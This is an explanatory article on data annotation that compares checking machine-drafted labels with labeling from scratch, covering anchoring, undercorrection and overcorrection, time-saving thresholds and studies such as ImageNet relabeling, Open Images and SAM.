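# Checking a machine's draft label versus labeling from scratch

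## The two ways of collecting a label and how to compare them

Data labeling, also called annotation, is the work of attaching answers to items: a breed to a photograph of a dog, a part of speech to a word, an occupation code to a line on a census form. Developers train machine-learning models on some of these labels and use others to measure how good the models are. The people who do the work, the annotators, can look at an item and give their own answer with no suggestion on the screen. That is labeling from scratch, and it produces an unassisted label. Alternatively, a model proposes an answer, the draft, and the annotator checks it. Verification is the general word for such checking. (Survey statisticians, who face the same choice when one clerk reviews another's codes, speak of dependent verification if the reviewer sees the first code and of independent verification if the reviewer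 codes the item afresh.)

Checking is often faster, which is the main reason projects choose it. But seeing a draft label also shifts people's judgment toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An annotator may approve a label that looks reasonable enough, even though they would have written a different one. How much this matters depends on the exact question on the screen and how one counts mistakes.

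### One photograph on four screens

ImageNet is a public collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, 24 of which are breeds of terrier. One of its photographs shows an American Staffordshire terrier. An annotator who labels it from scratch sees the photograph and the instructions and enters a class, which completes the record. But the annotator has to know the classes, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, judged it infeasible to ask untrained people to choose among all 1,000.

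An accept-or-reject interface removes that burden. The annotator sees the photograph with a draft label, say "Staffordshire bull terrier", and answers only whether it is right. In this example, the draft is a borderline error, which means it is wrong under the rules but close to the right answer. If the annotator answers "yes", the draft becomes the label, but after a "no" the right label could still be any of the other 999 classes.

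*Active Learning with Partial Feedback* (Hu, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "partial label" for the set of classes that the answers so far have not excluded. Each question asks about a class or a broader group of classes. A "no" removes those classes from the set, and a "yes" removes all the others. In the paper's example, a program asks whether a picture shows a dog, then a poodle, a hound, a Rhodesian and finally a dachshund, and it needs all five answers to reach a label. In simulations with 100,000 small images and 200 classes, a fixed scheme for splitting the remaining classes took 827,000 yes-or-no questions to label every image. The paper's best method for choosing questions took 484,000, or nearly five per image.

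A rejected draft label can still be worth keeping. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection in which a classifier drafts labels from a list of 19,794 classes and people verify them. The collection stores each "no" as a negative label, because a model also learns from labels for what a picture lacks. Any class that nobody verified stays unknown. Training images with verified labels have an average of 2.4 positive and 2.6 negative labels, so more than 19,700 classes are unknown for a typical photograph.

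In an approve-or-correct interface, the annotator sees the same photograph and the same draft but can replace the draft as well as approve it, so every item gets a full label. Rejecting a draft now takes more work, because the annotator must find the right breed, as in labeling from scratch, while the wrong one is still in view.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, built both kinds of screen for a different item, a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report. On one screen, participants saw a figure of 533, attributed to the AI, for the company's 2020 Scope 3 emissions (indirect emissions along its value chain) and were asked whether it was correct. Some participants who answered "incorrect" did not have to correct the figure, while others had to read the right one from the table and type it in.

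The fourth screen offers a short list. Tsipras and colleagues pooled the existing ImageNet label with the top five guesses of ten models, which gave about 14 candidates per photograph, and then dropped the candidates that few annotators accepted when they saw each one alone. Usually fewer than five were left. A second group of annotators saw these side by side, picked one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one. Annotators who pick a breed here have to choose it over the others listed, which no one does on an accept-or-reject screen. But the list is largely machine-generated, and annotators cannot pick the right breed if it is missing. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for historical documents, similarly shows people two conflicting machine outputs, on the reasoning that they then have no single suggestion to defer to.

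Large projects use these screens in sequence. In the pipeline behind *SAM 3* (2025), a model that outlines every object matching a phrase, annotators first accept or reject the drafted outlines. They then check whether the outlines cover all the matching objects in the picture. Pictures that fail the second check go to people who add, remove or redraw outlines by hand. The second check is needed because the first can't reveal a missing outline, such as a fourth dog when the model outlined only three.

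### Two error rates and an invented example

An annotator who checks drafts can make two kinds of error. Undercorrection is the share of wrong drafts that the annotator accepts, and overcorrection is the share of right drafts that the annotator rejects or changes. Computing either one requires knowing which drafts were wrong, so each draft is compared with a reference label, the label treated as true when counting errors.

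The table below sorts 1,000 invented items. The model drafted 900 of them correctly and 100 wrongly.

| | Draft is right (900) | Draft is wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator accepts | 891: correct | 60: undercorrection |
| Annotator rejects or changes | 9: overcorrection | 40: error caught |

Undercorrection is 60% (60 out of 100), and overcorrection is 1% (9 out of 900). Suppose the interface is approve-or-correct, the checkers fix all 40 of the errors they catch, and the 9 right drafts they change become wrong. The finished set then has 891 + 40 = 931 right labels, an accuracy of 93.1%. If an annotator labeling the same items from scratch gets 92% right, checking is more accurate, with 69 errors instead of 80.

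Yet 60 of those 69 errors are the model's mistakes that a person approved. The unaided annotator's 80 errors are slips and misreadings unrelated to the model. Beck and colleagues, citing earlier work by Fort and Sagot on part-of-speech labels, note that errors in checked drafts tend to be systematic, while those of people working alone are more random. Having several annotators vote tends to cancel out random slips, but not a mistake the model makes every time it labels a certain kind of terrier. A project can therefore reduce its total errors while making more systematic ones.

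Careless checkers can also produce accurate labels if the drafts are good. They could accept 70 of the 100 wrong drafts and still reach 92.1%, just above labeling from scratch. With a weaker model that drafts only 800 items correctly, checkers with the original two error rates would reach 87.2%, well below labeling from scratch. The reported accuracy of checked labels thus depends heavily on the model and may reveal little about the checking.

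With an accept-or-reject interface, the same judgments produce a different dataset. The checkers accept 951 drafts, of which 891 (93.7%) are right. All 60 wrong labels came from the model, and the 49 rejected items have no label. If the project drops those 49, it loses the items on which the model did worst, along with a few it got right.

Beck and colleagues define accuracy as the share of drafts that the annotator correctly judged as right or wrong. A wrong draft marked "incorrect" therefore counts as a success even if the annotator then types a wrong figure, although the quality of the finished dataset depends on the typed figure.

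### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of the two methods has to use the same items for both. *Affordance2Action* (2026) had reviewers accept, correct or reject 1,000 machine-made outlines for robot handling tasks, and compares their review times with a round figure of about 90 seconds for annotation from scratch. This gives a plausible estimate of the time saved but not a matched comparison, since easy outlines would be quick to draw as well as to review.

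Texts and labeling methods should then be assigned to annotators at random. For *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) prepared eight Czech texts of 1,250 words each, in which annotators marked how every word depends on another. A parser, a program that analyzes sentence structure, supplied the drafts. Two annotators worked on each text with drafts and two others without, and the pairs swapped methods from one text to the next. No annotator saw the same text twice, because in an older experiment by Rehbein and colleagues, annotators had labeled the same material repeatedly, and what they learned seems to have distorted the result. The rotation followed a fixed schedule and wasn't random, but it balances the annotators' experience about as well as is possible with four people.

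In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned five trained annotators to different roles for each of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. One annotator labeled the sentence from scratch, and a second reviewed those labels. Two more each reviewed the output of a different parser. The fifth ranked the competing labels wherever the three finished versions disagreed. Neither the reviewers nor the fifth annotator knew whether a person or a program had produced the labels, so opinions about machines could not bias their judgments. Two people worked on the version that began from scratch and only one on each of the others, so the design isolates the effect of where the first version came from but does not compare equal amounts of labor.

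Reference labels must come from people who did not see the draft. If the people making the reference approve the same 60 wrong drafts as the checkers, those errors are not counted and undercorrection appears to be zero. The Czech experiment may have a mild form of this problem. The people who wrote its guidelines made the reference by comparing all four annotations of a text and settling the differences, and two of the four had started as drafts. A parser error could go unexamined only if both unassisted annotators had also made it. This limits the damage, but the guideline writers still chose among versions that the parser had partly shaped.

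Beck and colleagues had expert labels from an earlier project and had planted the errors in the drafts themselves, so their two error rates are reliable. No group in their experiment read the tables without a draft on the screen, so the experiment can compare one way of checking with another but cannot show whether the same 2,784 people would have done better without a draft.

The clock has to run through the rejected drafts too. Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation*, write this down for the task of putting a box around an object. No series of checks is certain to end in an acceptable box, so someone may have to draw it after all. If a check takes t_V seconds, drawing takes t_D seconds and the annotator rejects the draft with probability q, then checking one draft and drawing on rejection takes on average

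t_V + q × t_D

seconds. Leaving out the second term can reverse a conclusion. In Open Images, where annotators saw up to four drafted boxes in turn for an object, a single check took 3.5 seconds. When Kuznetsova and colleagues divided all the checking time by the number of boxes accepted, the figure was 8.5 seconds per box. Drawing a box with a fast clicking technique took 7.4.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

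Many projects have no reference labels, so they report how often two annotators agree. This is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy when the annotators label from scratch, since two people who work separately and reach the same answer probably have a common reason for it. When both have seen the same draft, they may agree because of the draft, even if it is wrong.

If two checkers with the error rates in the invented example work separately on the same 1,000 drafts, and their lapses are unrelated, both will accept about 882 of the right drafts and 36 of the wrong ones, and both will repair another 16. They therefore agree on 934 items, or 93%. Two unaided annotators who are each right 92% of the time, and whose mistakes seldom coincide, agree on about 85%. Checking raises agreement by almost nine points but accuracy by only about one, and 36 of the agreed labels are wrong. That number would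 probably be higher with real checkers, who are likely to miss errors in the same hard drafts. If both checkers approved every draft, they would agree perfectly and leave all 100 errors in place.

Experiments with an unassisted comparison group show the same rise in agreement. Berzak and colleagues cite the 1993 study behind the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English, in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech labels when working from scratch and 96.5% when reviewing a program's output. In the Czech experiment, chance-corrected agreement on the type of relation between words rose from 0.96 without drafts to 0.99 with them. Accuracy was 94.5% without drafts and 95.0% with them, a difference within the margin of error, so the higher agreement did no visible harm but did not indicate better labels.

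The jump is far larger on a task with more room for interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had groups of five crowdworkers tag quotations from community conversations about health and vaccination. All five applied 8% of the tags GPT-4 had chosen for the same quotations when they worked without suggestions, and 38% when those tags were highlighted for them. As Schroeder and colleagues argue, giving several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises measured reliability, and a researcher who treats the higher number as an improvement is assuming that the model's reading was the better one.

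Some recent papers that check drafts without a group that labels from scratch state this limitation. For *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), three reviewers separately checked 60 labels drafted by a GPT-6 model and confirmed them all. The paper explicitly reports this as unanimous confirmation, not independent agreement. Inattentive reviewers would have produced the same result. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) scores a model's labels against one person's edits of those labels. It reports 0.909 for one part of the task, where 1 is a perfect match, and warns that using labels made from scratch would probably lower such scores. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on public comments about proposed U.S. regulations, one author reviewed drafts and upheld 97 of the 102 that could be decided. The five disagreements were all borderline. Labeling the 102 items again with the drafts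 hidden would show how many of the 97 were similar cases.

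## How much time checking saves, and when it saves none

Whether checking saves time depends on how often annotators accept the drafts. With t_V seconds for a check, t_D for labeling from scratch and a probability p that the annotator accepts the draft, the average time from the previous section becomes

t_V + (1 − p) × t_D

seconds. This is less than t_D only if

p > t_V / t_D.

Checking drafts saves a share p − t_V / t_D of labeling time, where p is the share of drafts accepted, t_V is the time to check a draft, and t_D is the time to label an item from scratch. If a check takes a quarter as long as labeling from scratch, the project saves time only if more than a quarter of the drafts pass. With 60% accepted, it would save 35%. Even if every draft passed, it would save only 75%, because someone still has to check each one.

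The rule counts only time, so careless checking appears to save more. When an annotator accepts a wrong draft, p goes up, and when an annotator barely looks at a draft, t_V goes down.

### Faster drawing weakens the case for checking

Konyushkova and colleagues derived this rule for boxes around objects, using timings from earlier experiments. Judging a drafted box takes 1.8 seconds, a figure from Papadopoulos and colleagues. Drawing a box the traditional way takes 25.5 seconds, because the annotator has to click on the corners of an imaginary rectangle, which often lie outside the object, and then adjust the box. Extreme clicking, a newer technique, takes 7 seconds. The annotator clicks on the object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points, and the software builds the box from them.

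With the slow tool, checking saves time if annotators accept more than 7% of the drafts (1.8 / 25.5). With the fast tool, they must accept more than 26% (1.8 / 7).

One of the paper's test cases falls between these two thresholds. The drafts came from a weak detector, a model trained to locate objects using images labeled only with the names of the objects in them. A draft passed if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. The reported times imply that about 17% of the first drafts passed. With the slow tool, checking the first draft and drawing the box if it failed took 23.0 seconds on average, 10% less than drawing straight away. With the fast tool, the same procedure on the same drafts took 7.6 seconds, 9% longer than drawing straight away.

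The time saved also depends on the required quality. When an overlap of 0.5 was enough, about 39% of the first drafts passed, and one check saved time with either tool.

These tests used a program instead of human annotators. It accepted a draft exactly when the draft met the required overlap, and it counted 1.8 seconds for each check. The program took no longer on close calls and never accepted a bad box, so the results show what the rule implies under realistic timings but don't measure how fast people work.

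### Choosing between checking and drawing for each image

An average acceptance rate can hide large differences between images. A detector will probably find a lone cat on a plain background on the first attempt, but may need many attempts to find a potted plant in a cluttered room. Konyushkova and colleagues therefore built a system that estimates p separately for every drafted box.

The system starts from a small set of images that already have correct boxes. The detector drafts boxes for these images, and a program marks which ones an annotator would accept. A small neural network then learns to predict acceptance from the detector's confidence, the size of the box, the scores of the other drafts in the image and the class of the object. For a new image, the system shows the annotator the drafts whose predicted chance of acceptance exceeds t_V / t_D, one at a time in order of confidence.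 If the annotator rejects them all, or if no draft exceeds that threshold, the annotator draws the box.

The paper proves that no other plan has a shorter expected time, provided the probabilities are correct and the most likely drafts come first. The proof first shows that swapping two neighboring drafts to put the more likely one first can only shorten the expected series of checks. It then shows that adding one more check before drawing changes the expected time by (t_V − p × t_D) times the chance of reaching that check, which saves time exactly when p exceeds t_V / t_D.

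The table gives average seconds per finished box when drafts had to meet the stricter standard of 0.7.

| Procedure | Slow drawing, weak detector | Fast drawing, weak detector | Fast drawing, strong detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always draw | 25.50 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Check one draft, then draw | 23.01 | 7.62 | 3.45 |
| Check every draft, then draw | 42.29 | 31.82 | 8.83 |
| Decide for each image | 23.07 | 6.81 | 3.42 |

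Deciding for each image barely beats the best simple procedure in any of these columns. Its advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand which simple procedure is best, and the wrong one can be much slower. With a weak detector and fast drawing, going through every draft takes more than four times as long as drawing. Deciding for each image made its largest gain with slow drawing, a weak detector and the looser standard, where it took 12.6 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the best fixed procedure. With a strong detector and the looser standard, it was slightly slower than a fixed two checks, at 2.73 seconds compared with 2.45.

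The right choice also changes during a project, because the detector improves as labels accumulate. In another simulation with fast drawing, Konyushkova and colleagues retrained the detector after each batch of images. The system assigned drawing almost every time at first, then assigned checking more and more often. By the end, 56% of the boxes came from accepted drafts and 44% from drawing.

### Open Images switched from checking to drawing

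Kuznetsova and colleagues faced the same choice with real annotators and millions of boxes. They began with checking, which produced 1.5 million boxes. Checking took 8.5 seconds per accepted box, which the paper compares with 25.5 seconds for drawing a box in the older ImageNet competition data, so checking appears to have been three times as fast.

That comparison is loose because the two figures come from different annotators working on different images. The 8.5 seconds also leaves out the time annotators later spent drawing boxes for the objects on which checking failed.

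The team then helped invent extreme clicking, a way of drawing boxes that took its annotators 7.4 seconds per box. They used it for all the remaining boxes, including 13.1 million in the training set. Kuznetsova and colleagues explain that drawing now took about as long as checking, was easier to deploy and gave more accurate boxes. Checking had also required a lot of training. After one round of practice, annotators still accepted 15% of drafts that hardly touched the object. Most needed three rounds of 360 boxes each to qualify, and one in five needed a fourth round.

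By the project's timings, the break-even acceptance rate is 47% (3.5 seconds to check a draft, divided by 7.4 seconds to draw). Annotators accepted 48% of the first detector's top drafts, so checking one draft and drawing only if it was rejected would have saved almost no time. They accepted 70% of the last detector's top drafts, and at that rate the same procedure would have averaged 5.7 seconds, 23% less than drawing alone. The project may therefore have lost some speed when it dropped checking entirely, but much less than the comparison with 25.5 seconds suggests.

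### Video, where one correction repairs many frames

The savings are much larger when a single correction fixes many labels. *SAM 2* (2024) presents a Meta model that follows an object through a video. In its controlled comparison, three groups of annotators outlined the same 452 objects in 169 videos. The first group outlined each object separately in every frame, which took 37.8 seconds per frame. The second outlined it once, let the model carry the outline forward, and redrew it wherever it had drifted, which took 7.4 seconds per frame. The third could adjust a drifting outline with a few clicks instead of redrawing it, and took 4.5 seconds per frame.

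Most of the saving comes from frames that needed no edits, since annotators in the last group edited only 19% of frames. If each edit had taken the full 37.8 seconds and the other frames no time, the average would have been about 7.2 seconds per frame. The actual average was lower, so the edits must also have been quicker. Annotators in the last group used 2.7 clicks per edited frame, compared with 4.8 in the first group.

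The first group already had help from an earlier model, SAM, which turns clicks on a still image into an outline. The eightfold difference therefore measures the added benefit of carrying outlines from frame to frame when drawing them is already fast. Quality seems to have held up for large objects. Two outlines counted as matching when their overlap exceeded 0.75. By that measure, all of the last group's outlines of large objects matched the first group's, but only 73% of its outlines of small objects did. Some of that gap may be harmless, since a difference of a few pixels lowers the overlap more for a small outline.

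### Text: real savings, weak comparisons

Most text tools let annotators correct a draft instead of only rejecting it, and the rule needs a small change for this. If a correction takes t_C seconds, checking pays when

t_V + (1 − p) × t_C < t_D.

Even drafts that are usually wrong can save time if correcting them is much quicker than labeling from scratch. Drafts have to be right more often to save time when corrections are slower, for instance because the annotator has to undo several linked labels first.

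Correcting a program's labels was already an attractive method when Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) presented the Penn Treebank in *Building a large annotated corpus of English*. *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English* describes an experiment in which correcting an automatic tagger's part-of-speech tags was faster, more consistent and more accurate than tagging by hand. Part-of-speech tags suit the method because every word needs one, most are easy for a program to assign, and an annotator who agrees with a tag can read on.

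Later measurements in more specialized text also show savings, but practice and differences between documents often distort the results. In *tagtog* (Cejuela, McQuilton and colleagues, 2014), two curators, who extract facts from papers for biological databases, marked gene names in full-text articles. Each labeled 20 articles by hand. The software learned from those labels and drafted labels for 20 more articles, which the same curator then corrected. The expert's time fell by 38%, from 6 hours 34 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes. The other curator, who had no expertise in this kind of annotation, took 48% less time, down from 9 hours 19 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes.

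Each curator labeled the assisted articles second, after many hours with the tool and the task, and these were different articles from the unassisted ones. A beginner has more to learn from the first 20 articles than an expert does, so practice alone could explain why the beginner's time fell further. Cejuela and colleagues acknowledge that they could not yet separate the effect of the drafts from the effect of familiarity with the tool.

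*Markup* (Dobbie, Strafford and colleagues, 2021) used a better design. Four experienced annotators marked prescriptions in two sets of 25 clinic letters. Two worked by hand on the first set and with drafts on the second, and the other two did the reverse, so neither method had the easier letters. The paper reports that drafts cut the time by 14.2%, or 11 minutes, but its table gives averages of 47.7 minutes by hand and 36.7 with drafts, a 23% reduction. Both percentages are based on eight timings, which varied widely between annotators. The two who worked by hand on the second set took 35 and 63 minutes.

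*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gain among these text experiments, but that gain is also the hardest to interpret. Four policy experts assigned topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one interview from scratch and on another with topics drafted by GPT-4. The average speed rose from 96 to 225 words per minute, leaving out one expert who was interrupted repeatedly and took around 30 minutes with either method. The other three went from 110 to 130, from 92 to 215, and from 87 to 330. Each expert's two interviews were different, so part of any individual change may come from the text.

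A speed of 330 words per minute is faster than most people read silently, and the experts were also supposed to weigh 20 possible topics for each paragraph. They probably saved some of the time by reading less. Their labels also moved toward GPT-4's drafts. Chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4 averaged 0.44 when the experts worked from scratch and 0.72 when they saw its topics.

Experts who saw the model's output also seemed to be swayed by it at an earlier stage of the same study, when they drew up the list of topics. Two experts who worked without the model produced a joint list of 27 topics. The two who saw the model's list of 22 ended up with 12, and most of their edits merged or deleted its topics. After discussion, all four agreed on 20 topics, five of which the model's list did not cover at all. One of these was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping although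 it took up a small part of the interviews. With two people in each group, personal style could explain some of the difference in length. But if the aided experts saved time by not looking for topics of their own, that would also explain why their list was narrower.

Recent measurements with language models mostly show smaller savings. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), annotators marked the opinions a text expressed about particular features of a product or service. With a language model's suggestions, their average time per example fell 30%, from 34.8 seconds to 24.2. The test used only eight paired averages, but the difference was statistically significant. The paper also cites savings of 36% for X-ray images and 73% for spotting propaganda in tweets, so the time saved evidently depends heavily on the task.

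In two experiments on extracting data from medical papers, machine drafts saved about a quarter of the time. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers each did 360 tasks extracting details of clinical trials, a random half of them with drafts. The tasks with drafts took 83 seconds on average, compared with 114 for the rest, and accuracy was 0.85 compared with 0.80. The researchers noted that the drafts contained mistakes but helped them find the relevant passage quickly, so in this work a wrong draft can still save time if it leads the reader to the right passage.

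*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a randomized trial in which participants worked both with and without machine drafts. They took 27.5 minutes with drafts and 34.5 without. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved, so the drafts may have saved no time.

### When the saving disappears

A draft mainly saves the work of recording an answer. If the annotator spends most of the time working out the answer, checking a draft (t_V) takes nearly as long as labeling from scratch (t_D), and checking saves time only if almost every draft is right.

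*SAM 3* describes a task in which drafted outlines saved little time. Annotators received photographs with phrases naming particular foods and drinks and had to outline every match. In most cases the photograph did not contain the item. Labeling from scratch took 90 seconds per phrase on average, and starting from drafted outlines took 86. When the item was absent, annotators needed 71 seconds to establish this without drafts and 70 with them. The paper notes that they had to do more research to understand such specific phrases. A drafted outline does not show them what an unfamiliar dish looks like.

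Splitting the work into separate questions saved more time than the drafts did. When annotators did the pipeline's two checks first and corrected only the pictures that failed, the average fell to 50 seconds. Nearly all of that gain came from absent items, which took 30 seconds, presumably because answering a yes-or-no question is quicker than doing an open drawing task. Items that were present still took just over 200 seconds. When models answered the two checking questions instead of people, the average fell to 23 seconds.

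Drafts can also create work. For video in *SAM 3*, the full process of checking and correcting drafts took 3,221 seconds per phrase, 40% longer than the 2,307 seconds for labeling from scratch. Annotators found 9% more objects with drafts, which drew their attention to things that people working alone had missed. That may be worth the extra time for a project that needs complete labels, but the work was still about 27% slower per object found. Schroeder and colleagues also found no time saving from GPT-4's suggestions, although their assisted annotators had an extra question to answer. Slow software can add time too. The part of Markup that fills in prescription details took an average of 20 seconds on a sample of five documents, and any such wait belongs in t_V.

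When drafts are often wrong, annotators still have to do most of the labeling. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) tested drafts for FrameNet, a project that records what kind of situation a word evokes and which phrases name the participants. Annotators had to improve 65% of the drafted annotations and created another 17.5% from scratch, so they kept at most about one in six unchanged. The time per sentence fell only slightly, and the paper concludes that speed is not the best argument for using such drafts.

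The same drafting method can work well on one collection and badly on another. *Iterative Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection* (Adhikari and Huttunen, 2020) simulated a project in which a detector drafts boxes for 50 images at a time and learns from each corrected batch. It counted every box a person would have to add or remove. Compared with drawing all the boxes by hand, the number of actions fell by 76% for a better detector on video frames from inside a university, but by only 3% for a weaker detector on a varied collection with 20 classes. These counts don't measure time and leave out the work of looking at correct drafts, so a 3% reduction would almost certainly mean slower work overall.

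The time saved also depends on when it is measured, because drafts improve as a project goes on. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes nine rounds of correcting a program's analysis of medieval Latin sentences, with the program retrained on the results. In the first round, the annotator changed 54% of the drafted word analyses and needed 2.57 minutes per sentence. From the fifth round on, the annotator changed between 14% and 18%, and by the last round a sentence took half a minute. No group worked from scratch for comparison, so the fivefold gain in speed combines the effects of better drafts and the annotator's 33 hours of practice. The paper attributes the remaining corrections partly to sentences whose Latin is grammatically ambiguous, where further training is unlikely to help.

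## Why near-miss labels pass when they are judged alone

Checking a draft is quick partly because it is an easier task. The checker decides whether one label is acceptable, while an annotator who labels from scratch has to find the best one. For some photographs, a label can seem acceptable without being the best, so even a careful checker with no special faith in the machine can pass a wrong draft. Haste and misplaced trust let more errors through.

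### A label can be acceptable without being the best

Let s(d) be how well a label d fits an item in the annotator's judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. On an accept-or-reject screen, the checker accepts the draft if its fit reaches some threshold c:

s(d) ≥ c.

Someone who chooses a label compares the candidates and takes the one with the highest fit. If b is the right label and also the best fit, a wrong draft d passes the check but would lose the comparison whenever

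c ≤ s(d) < s(b).

A careful annotator looking at the earlier photograph of the American Staffordshire terrier might rate the fit of "American Staffordshire terrier" at 0.90, "Staffordshire bull terrier" at 0.80 and "poodle" at 0.05, and accept any label rated 0.60 or higher. Judging each label alone, the annotator would reject "poodle" but accept "Staffordshire bull terrier", because the dog does look like one. The same annotator would pick the right breed if given all three names to choose from.

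A stricter threshold reduces undercorrection but increases overcorrection. Suppose that in another photograph a sofa hides half of an American Staffordshire terrier, so the right name has a fit of only 0.70 and the other terrier name has a fit of 0.50. The threshold must be above 0.80 to reject the wrong draft for the clear photograph, but no higher than 0.70 to accept the right draft for the obscured one, so no single threshold does both. An annotator who compares the two names gets both photographs right, because only the order of the fits matters.

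This is an idealized picture. A checker who knows dog breeds may think of the rival name without help, which makes the yes-or-no question a comparison too. An annotator who sees no difference between the breeds judges both names to fit equally well and has to guess between them.

### How ImageNet's labels passed

ImageNet's official labels came from checks of this kind, although the drafts came from image searches and not from a classifier. Its creators took class names from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and searched the web for each name in several languages. Each photograph's draft label was the class they had searched for, so a result for "whippet dog" was labeled a whippet. Crowdworkers then looked at a grid of photographs for one class, with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and selected every photograph that contained the object. Photographs with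 a convincing majority of votes entered the collection. Tsipras and colleagues point out that the workers did not know what the other classes were, so someone checking photographs of one terrier breed could not know that the list included 23 others.

Tsipras and colleagues tested how well such checks filter out errors by repeating them on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, with about 14 possible labels per photograph instead of one. Each label for a photograph appeared on a separate grid, and nine people judged each grid. People selected another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the photographs, and at least half as often for more than 70%. Even when a photograph seemed to show a single object, as many as ten labels often had the support of two or more people.

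The second group of annotators saw the surviving labels side by side and settled on substantially fewer for the main object. We would expect this if people accept several names for an object but prefer one.

But part of that drop follows from the design. Annotators were told to pick only one label per object and to guess if unsure. When nine people each name one main label, at most four labels can receive two votes, whereas the separate grids had no such limit. The candidates had also already been through the first task. And the second task covered only 6,761 of the photographs, because the researchers left out those where the official label was the clear favorite and 150 where nobody had selected it.

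The figure of nearly 40% shows that, for a large share of photographs, separate yes-or-no votes would not have singled out the official label. If the image search had delivered such a photograph under a different but similar name, that name might well have passed instead. But the figure is not an error rate, because more than one label can be correct for the same photograph. More than a fifth of the photographs contain objects from several classes. In 650 of these 2,156 photographs, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the one in the official label. Some classes are also close to synonyms. ImageNet separates "laptop computer" from "notebook computer", and the original workers sometimes saw the same Wikipedia link for both.

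When people saw the candidate labels together, the main label they chose matched the official one for only about 80% of the photographs, although the official label was always on the list. People also confused similar classes, such as dog breeds, more often than a standard classifier did. No group labeled the photographs from scratch, so the experiment can't show how either way of judging suggested labels compares with unassisted work.

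### Putting the rivals on the screen

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of labels that look plausible until one sees the alternatives. One photograph shows a feather boa but has the official label "quill". Another shows a school bus but is labeled "passenger car", although ImageNet also has a "school bus" label. Most people can tell the two vehicles apart, so they would probably miss the error only because nothing reminded them of that option.

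The paper describes a new set of labels for the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to test ImageNet models. Six models proposed labels, and the official label was always among the candidates. When all the models agreed with the official label, the researchers kept it without human review, which left 24,889 photographs to judge. Five people looked at each of these, with up to eight candidate labels on the screen. For each candidate, they answered "yes" if 95% sure the object was present, "no" if 95% sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise.

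This screen combines a threshold with a comparison. Annotators see the competing labels together but answer for each one separately, so a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse can keep all three labels. The 95% rule replaces each annotator's private threshold with a stated one, and annotators can answer "maybe" in cases where a yes-or-no screen would force them to choose.

Beyer and colleagues then combined the five answers with a statistical method that estimates each annotator's error rates and uses them to weight the votes. They tested the results on 256 photographs that five computer vision experts had labeled. Even with simple majority voting, 90.8% of the labels kept were right, but the method found only 71.8% of the labels the experts considered valid. The weighted method produced a final set of 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The researchers discarded the remaining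 3,163 photographs, which had no label.

For animals, Beyer and colleagues counted the official label as a sixth annotator's vote, because identifying animals often requires expert knowledge and the official labels indirectly draw on expert websites. This is a sensible way to use scarce expertise, but it lets the official labels influence the results for the classes in which near misses are hardest to see. The new labels were much cleaner than the official ones overall but only about as good for such fine distinctions. The researchers did not test the same candidates both singly and together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the side-by-side display alone.

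In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had annotators study the classes before labeling any photographs. The researchers divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related ones, typically of about seven classes each. Seven trained annotators examined the photographs in each class of a group, wrote working definitions and noted the features that separate similar classes. The paper calls this step the inverse of the original procedure, in which workers saw an image and verified a given label.

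The project found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong. Going by the paper's counts, this includes the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any ImageNet class. All of these labels had passed the original check, but we can't blame every error on judging labels one at a time. The project's annotators also revised class definitions as they went and saw predictions from several models, and nobody compared their screen with a simpler one.

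One of the corrections shows the limits of comparing labels. A snake officially labeled "Saharan horned viper" was actually a sidewinder. The two species evolved separately but look almost identical to a non-expert, so even someone shown both names could easily have chosen wrongly. The annotators confirmed the answer by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

The word used as a label can also be too broad. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes extensive mislabeling in four ImageNet classes from the weasel family. In American English, "weasel" often refers to the whole family, so a checker who sees only that word and accepts any of the four animals may be using it in its ordinary sense. A list of all four names would at least show the checker that the dataset needs a narrower meaning.

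### Does comparison help in controlled experiments?

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 600 people to four groups. Each person labeled 16 ImageNet photographs and could search all the classes. One group saw no suggestions, another saw a classifier's top suggestion, and a third saw its top ten. The fourth saw a list of suggestions that grew longer when the classifier was less certain. The researchers designed this list to contain the right label about 95% of the time on ordinary photographs.

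On hard photographs for which this variable list averaged eight labels, people got 55.6% right with one suggestion, 64.5% with ten and 74.2% with the variable list. The 95% intervals for one suggestion and for the variable list do not overlap, but the interval for ten suggestions overlaps both. On another set of hard photographs, the variable list averaged about 51 labels, and people got only 52.8% right with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that reading so many labels was too much work.

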